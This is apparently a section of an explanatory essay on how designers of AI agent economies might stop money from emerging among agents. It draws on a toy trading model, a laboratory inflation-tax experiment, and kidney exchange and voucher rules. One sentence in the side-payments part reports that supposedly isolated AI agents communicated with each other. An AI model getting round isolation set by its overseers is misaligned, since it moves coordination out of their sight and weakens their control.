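Expiry is a weak restriction unless it is very fast. Suppose Bens refuse apples, and each toothbrush has a 20% chance of expiring before the next meeting. An Ann whose toothbrush expires makes new apples without penalty. The share of Anns who have a toothbrush at the start of a period then falls from 50% to about 36%. Anns and Bens each consume 27% less. Cleos consume 27% more, because Anns whose toothbrushes expired return with apples to trade for another. Toothbrushes still circulate, since Anns have no other way to get chickens.

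Expiry could also create a second currency. With fewer Anns carrying toothbrushes, a Ben is less likely to get one for his chicken, so apples become more valuable to him. A lone Ben would accept apples until their extra storage cost reached 0.191, up from 0.150. At an extra cost of 0.17, Bens who used to refuse apples would start to take them.

A limit on holdings does even less to stop circulation. This market already limits each agent to one object, and it still has money. A limit does prevent hoarding, and one that leaves no spare room also raises the acceptance threshold.

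A charge for holding toothbrushes could change which other good circulates with them. Suppose toothbrushes cost nothing to store, chickens cost 0.01 and apples cost 0.07. Toothbrushes and apples then both serve as money. A charge of 0.04 per period on toothbrushes makes chickens the cheapest good to hold, which turns the market into Model B. Either chickens or apples may then circulate alongside toothbrushes, depending on what agents expect of each other. Agents keep using toothbrushes either way, although the charge was meant to discourage this.

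### A tax on money in the laboratory

*Money, inflation tax, and trading behavior* (Babutsidze, Bonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested a charge of this kind on people. In Osaka, 270 students in 15 groups of 18 played the three-good market with worthless tokens added. Each student could hold either one good or one token. Students gained 130 points for consuming the right good and lost 30 for making a new one. Each round, they also lost 4 points for storing a toothbrush, 10 for a chicken or 20 for apples, but nothing for holding a token.

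Every group played five games, in which 2, 6 or 10 of the 18 students started with tokens. In two of the games, the software had an 8% chance of confiscating each token in each round. The holder of a confiscated token then had to make a new good, and the software spent the token on someone else's good, so the number of tokens stayed the same. Economists call this an inflation tax, because inflation also reduces the wealth of people who hold money.

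If we count only the production cost, the tax costs an average of 2.4 points per round, less than storing a toothbrush. But an Ann who loses a token also has to start again with apples. Babutsidze and colleagues calculate that with six tokens, the full cost to her is about 6.75 points per round. She should therefore refuse to swap a toothbrush for a token but still swap apples for one. The table shows how often students offered each trade.

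| Offer | 6 tokens, no tax | 6 tokens, taxed | 10 tokens, no tax | 10 tokens, taxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann offers a toothbrush for a token | 60% | 35% | 44% | 23% |
| Cleo offers a toothbrush for a token | 73% | 54% | 83% | 50% |
| Ann offers apples for a token | 94% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Ben offers a chicken for a token | 80% | 74% | 82% | 69% |
| Ben offers a chicken for apples | 24% | 28% | 32% | 21% |

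The tax made students less willing to give up toothbrushes, the closest substitute for tokens. Students with goods that cost more to store mostly kept accepting tokens. So the tax moved some students from the official money towards commodity money, but tokens remained in use in every version of the game.

The effect on Anns grew with experience. With six taxed tokens, their offers of toothbrushes for tokens fell from 50% early in the games to 29% later. A short test of a holding charge could therefore underestimate its effect.

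The last row of the table shows speculative trade. With six tokens, the theory predicted that the tax would stop Bens from taking apples, because Anns would hold more toothbrushes and Bens could get them directly for chickens. It also predicted that consumption would then fall by 22%. Instead, Bens offered to take apples slightly more often, and consumption rose by 2.5%. With ten tokens, Bens offered to take apples less often, and consumption fell by 12%. Babutsidze and colleagues conclude that the tax had no significant effect on speculation overall. But few Bens speculated even without the tax, so there was little speculation to discourage. Agents that had learned to rely on apples might react more strongly.

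The number of tokens mattered more than the tax. Without the tax, average consumption fell from 26.5 points per round with two tokens to 15.3 with ten, because a student with a token had no room for a good and so had nothing anyone could consume. A designer who combines an official currency with a tight limit on holdings should therefore issue few tokens, or let agents hold them separately from goods.

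Babutsidze and colleagues also calculated how much students would consume if everyone gave up a good whenever their partner wanted to consume it. In the game with two tokens, students consumed only 61% of that amount, which was 94% of the amount predicted for trade with money. The students had no record of each other's conduct, so this does not show how well a public record would have worked.

### Kidney exchange, where the law forbids money

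Kidney exchange has operated under a barter-only rule for years, even though the participants all have money. About 35% of patients with a friend or relative willing to donate cannot accept that person's kidney for biological reasons, according to *Vouchers for Future Kidney Transplants to Overcome "Chronological Incompatibility"* (Veale, Capron and colleagues, 2017). Buying one from somebody else is a crime under the US Code's *Prohibition of organ purchases*, which bans transferring a human organ for "valuable consideration" and sets penalties of up to $50,000 and five years in prison.

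This wording, which dates from 1984, left it unclear whether two families could swap kidneys. In March 2007, the Department of Justice's *Legality of Alternative Organ Donation Practices* concluded that they could, because a donor in a swap gets no financial gain, only a better chance of a transplant for the intended patient, and because an unclear criminal law should be read narrowly. The same reasoning covered donors who give a kidney to a stranger so that their own patient moves up the waiting list for kidneys from deceased donors. In December 2007, Congress added an explicit exemption for swaps among two or more incompatible pairs, as long as all the pairs enter a single agreement and nobody receives anything else of value.

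In the simplest swap, the donor in each of two pairs gives a kidney to the other pair's patient. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver (2007) point out in *Efficient Kidney Exchange* that this requires a double coincidence of wants. They find that adding three-way swaps substantially increases the number of possible transplants, while larger swaps add less. Many donors are compatible with many patients, so small loops are easier to find than in the example with 12 agents. In their general model, the largest swap needed for an efficient result has as many pairs as there are types. This also holds for Ann, Ben and Cleo, who represent three types and need a three-way swap.

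Chains don't need a loop. A chain begins with someone who gives a kidney to no particular patient. The patient who receives it has a donor, who gives to a patient in another pair, and so on. Veale and colleagues cite an average of 4.7 transplants for each donor who starts a chain. Surgeons at first did all the operations in a chain at the same time, but later spread them over weeks or months. A donor can then back out and break the chain, but the next pair still has its own kidney to trade.

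Nobody in any of these arrangements can accept a kidney in order to trade it later, because it lasts a day or two at most outside the body, suits only some patients, and stays with whoever receives it. These biological limits have the same effect as rules that impose expiry and ban resale, and central matching makes up for some of the trade they prevent.

Requiring pairs to give and receive in the same swap or chain can leave many patients without a kidney they could otherwise have received. *Unpaired Kidney Exchange* (Akbarpour, Combe and colleagues, 2023) used French medical records to simulate dropping this requirement. A patient could receive any compatible kidney, and that patient's donor would give to someone else when needed. If a donor gave first, the system would owe that donor's patient a kidney. In the simulation, 63% of patients received a kidney, compared with less than 40% under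 either swaps or chains. A planner who knew in advance which pairs would arrive could reach only 64%.

So a record of who is owed a kidney recovered almost everything that barter had lost, without a currency. Akbarpour and colleagues compare the entries to tokens worth +1 and −1, but each stays attached to a specific patient or donor, so nobody can spend it on something else. The main drawback is delay. The median wait was 245 days for patients whose donors had already given, and 339 days for donors whose patients had already received a kidney. During that time, donors may change their minds or become too ill to donate. However, the results barely changed when simulated donors backed out at ten times the rate assumed in the medical literature.

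Central matching also works only if people use it. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) finds that hospitals arrange most American exchanges themselves rather than through national platforms. It estimates that fixing this and other failures could increase transplants by 30 to 63%. Hospitals bypass the platforms partly because they are not rewarded enough for submitting patients and donors. An online appendix estimates the benefit of rewarding them with points. If hospitals could spend such points only on transplants for their own patients, the points would be an official currency with very tight limits.

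### Is a kidney voucher money?

Since 2014, American donors have been able to give a kidney now in return for a relative's priority for one later. The first to do so was a 64-year-old judge whose four-year-old grandson was likely to need a transplant in 10 to 15 years, when the judge would probably be too old to donate. The judge's kidney started a chain of three transplants, and his grandson received a voucher that gives him priority for a kidney from the end of a future chain if he needs one.

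These vouchers have become popular. The National Kidney Registry's *100-Year Voucher Simulation* (2025) counts 1,164 voucher donations in 2024. In 314 of them, the donor named only relatives who had no immediate need. In the other 850, the donor named a patient who expected to need a transplant within a year. The registry's donors who had such a patient could have bartered, but 75% of them chose a voucher, a form of credit, in 2024, up from 17% in 2018.

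A voucher is an IOU from the registry, but it is not money, because several rules prevent anyone from accepting it in order to pass it on.

- The donor names the holder before the operation. The registry records that person's photo identification, blood group and tissue type, and checks them when the holder redeems the voucher.
- The holder cannot sell or transfer the voucher, and it expires if the holder dies or can no longer have a transplant.
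- The registry keeps vouchers as entries in its database. Veale and colleagues worried that a printed voucher might look like a gift voucher with a cash value.
- A donor can name several relatives, but according to the National Kidney Registry's *Voucher Program*, the first redemption cancels the others.

KFF Health News, in *This Gift Voucher Might Just Get You A Kidney*, also concludes that naming one holder makes a sale unlikely. A stranger could still secretly pay a donor to be named, so donors have to declare that they received nothing of value. Even if a secret sale took place, the voucher could not circulate because the buyer could not resell it.

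If holders could transfer their vouchers, this would change quickly. Relatives who stayed healthy would have something valuable they did not need, and others might accept vouchers as payment because somebody would always want a kidney. A designer who copies the scheme should therefore treat the ban on transfer as its most important rule. Under such a rule, Cleo could give Ben a toothbrush today and receive a claim on the operator for apples next week, provided that only she can use it.

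The operator also has to be able to honour these claims. The registry promises priority, not a kidney, and it tracks how many donors start chains for each voucher redeemed. This ratio fell from 3.0 in 2020 to 1.5 in 2024, as annual redemptions rose from 112 to 816. In the registry's simulations, the ratio stays above 1 for the next hundred years, even if donations eventually decline. But the registry says it still needs to estimate how long holders with blood type O would wait. An operator with enough goods overall may likewise run out of the particular good it promised an agent.

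### Payments the system cannot see

All these restrictions apply only to exchanges that the system can monitor. They do not stop agents' owners from paying each other in dollars. Similarly, binding items to accounts does not stop players from selling whole accounts, and prison rules do not stop relatives from settling debts by phone.

Separating the agents is harder than it sounds. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with each other. Agents that can exchange messages can also track debts, even if the trading software has no action for lending.

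The designer may not control the boundary. Tomašev and colleagues describe the permeability of an agent economy as a collective result of many people's choices, which no single actor can set. An operator can forbid its own users to trade apples for dollars, but it cannot prevent another company from opening a market for apples.

The law on organs has an advantage here because it applies to people wherever they pay, whether in a hospital or a car park. A designer could similarly make agents' owners responsible for side payments through a contract that lets the operator close their accounts. The operator would need to know who the owners are and would still have to detect the payments. Repeated one-sided trades between the same two owners are a good place to start looking.

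Tightening the rules inside the system can make this problem worse. In a three-way loop, a resale ban leaves every agent with something to gain from a deal outside the system. Central matching leaves them much less to gain from outside deals, because they can already get what they want.

### When to supply money instead

An official currency makes sense when wants form long loops, agents rarely meet the same partner twice, and the designer objects to a side effect of money rather than money itself. Rohit and Imas's agents, for example, all got what they wanted once they had money and an exchange. The designer can regulate an official currency directly, which is easier than suppressing each currency the agents improvise.

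The designer can limit hoarding by capping balances or charging agents for holding them. The Osaka experiment suggests that a moderate charge leaves the currency in use but pushes some agents towards goods that are cheap to hold. The currency must stay convenient, or agents may abandon it, as Diablo II's players abandoned gold.

To protect the human economy, the designer can restrict how agents convert their currency. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents might exchange a special currency for ordinary money or a computing budget, and that these exchanges be regulated and perhaps overseen by humans. The operator can then monitor the official exchanges. But if conversion is too restricted, owners have a reason to trade the currency privately.

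The next table suggests where to start for each purpose.

| Purpose | Where to start | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| See which trading habits agents develop | supply no currency and add no other restriction | whether agents have loops of wants, so that a currency would be useful |
| Stop one particular object from circulating | let whoever first receives it use it but not pass it on | which good replaces it, and how much trade falls |
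| Prevent any currency, when the system knows what agents want | central matching with multi-way swaps, then a ban on resale | whether agents keep trades out of the system |
| Prevent any currency, when agents need to give now and receive later | claims that only a named agent can redeem, or a public record with gifts allowed | new identities, transfers of claims, and whether the operator can honour them |
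| Prevent hoarding | a cap or holding charge that covers every durable good | extra accounts under the same owner |
| Keep the agents' economy apart from the human one | an official currency with regulated conversion | private sales between owners |
| Help strangers trade many goods | an official currency and an exchange, with no unlimited debt | the number of tokens, and whether agents still prefer another good |
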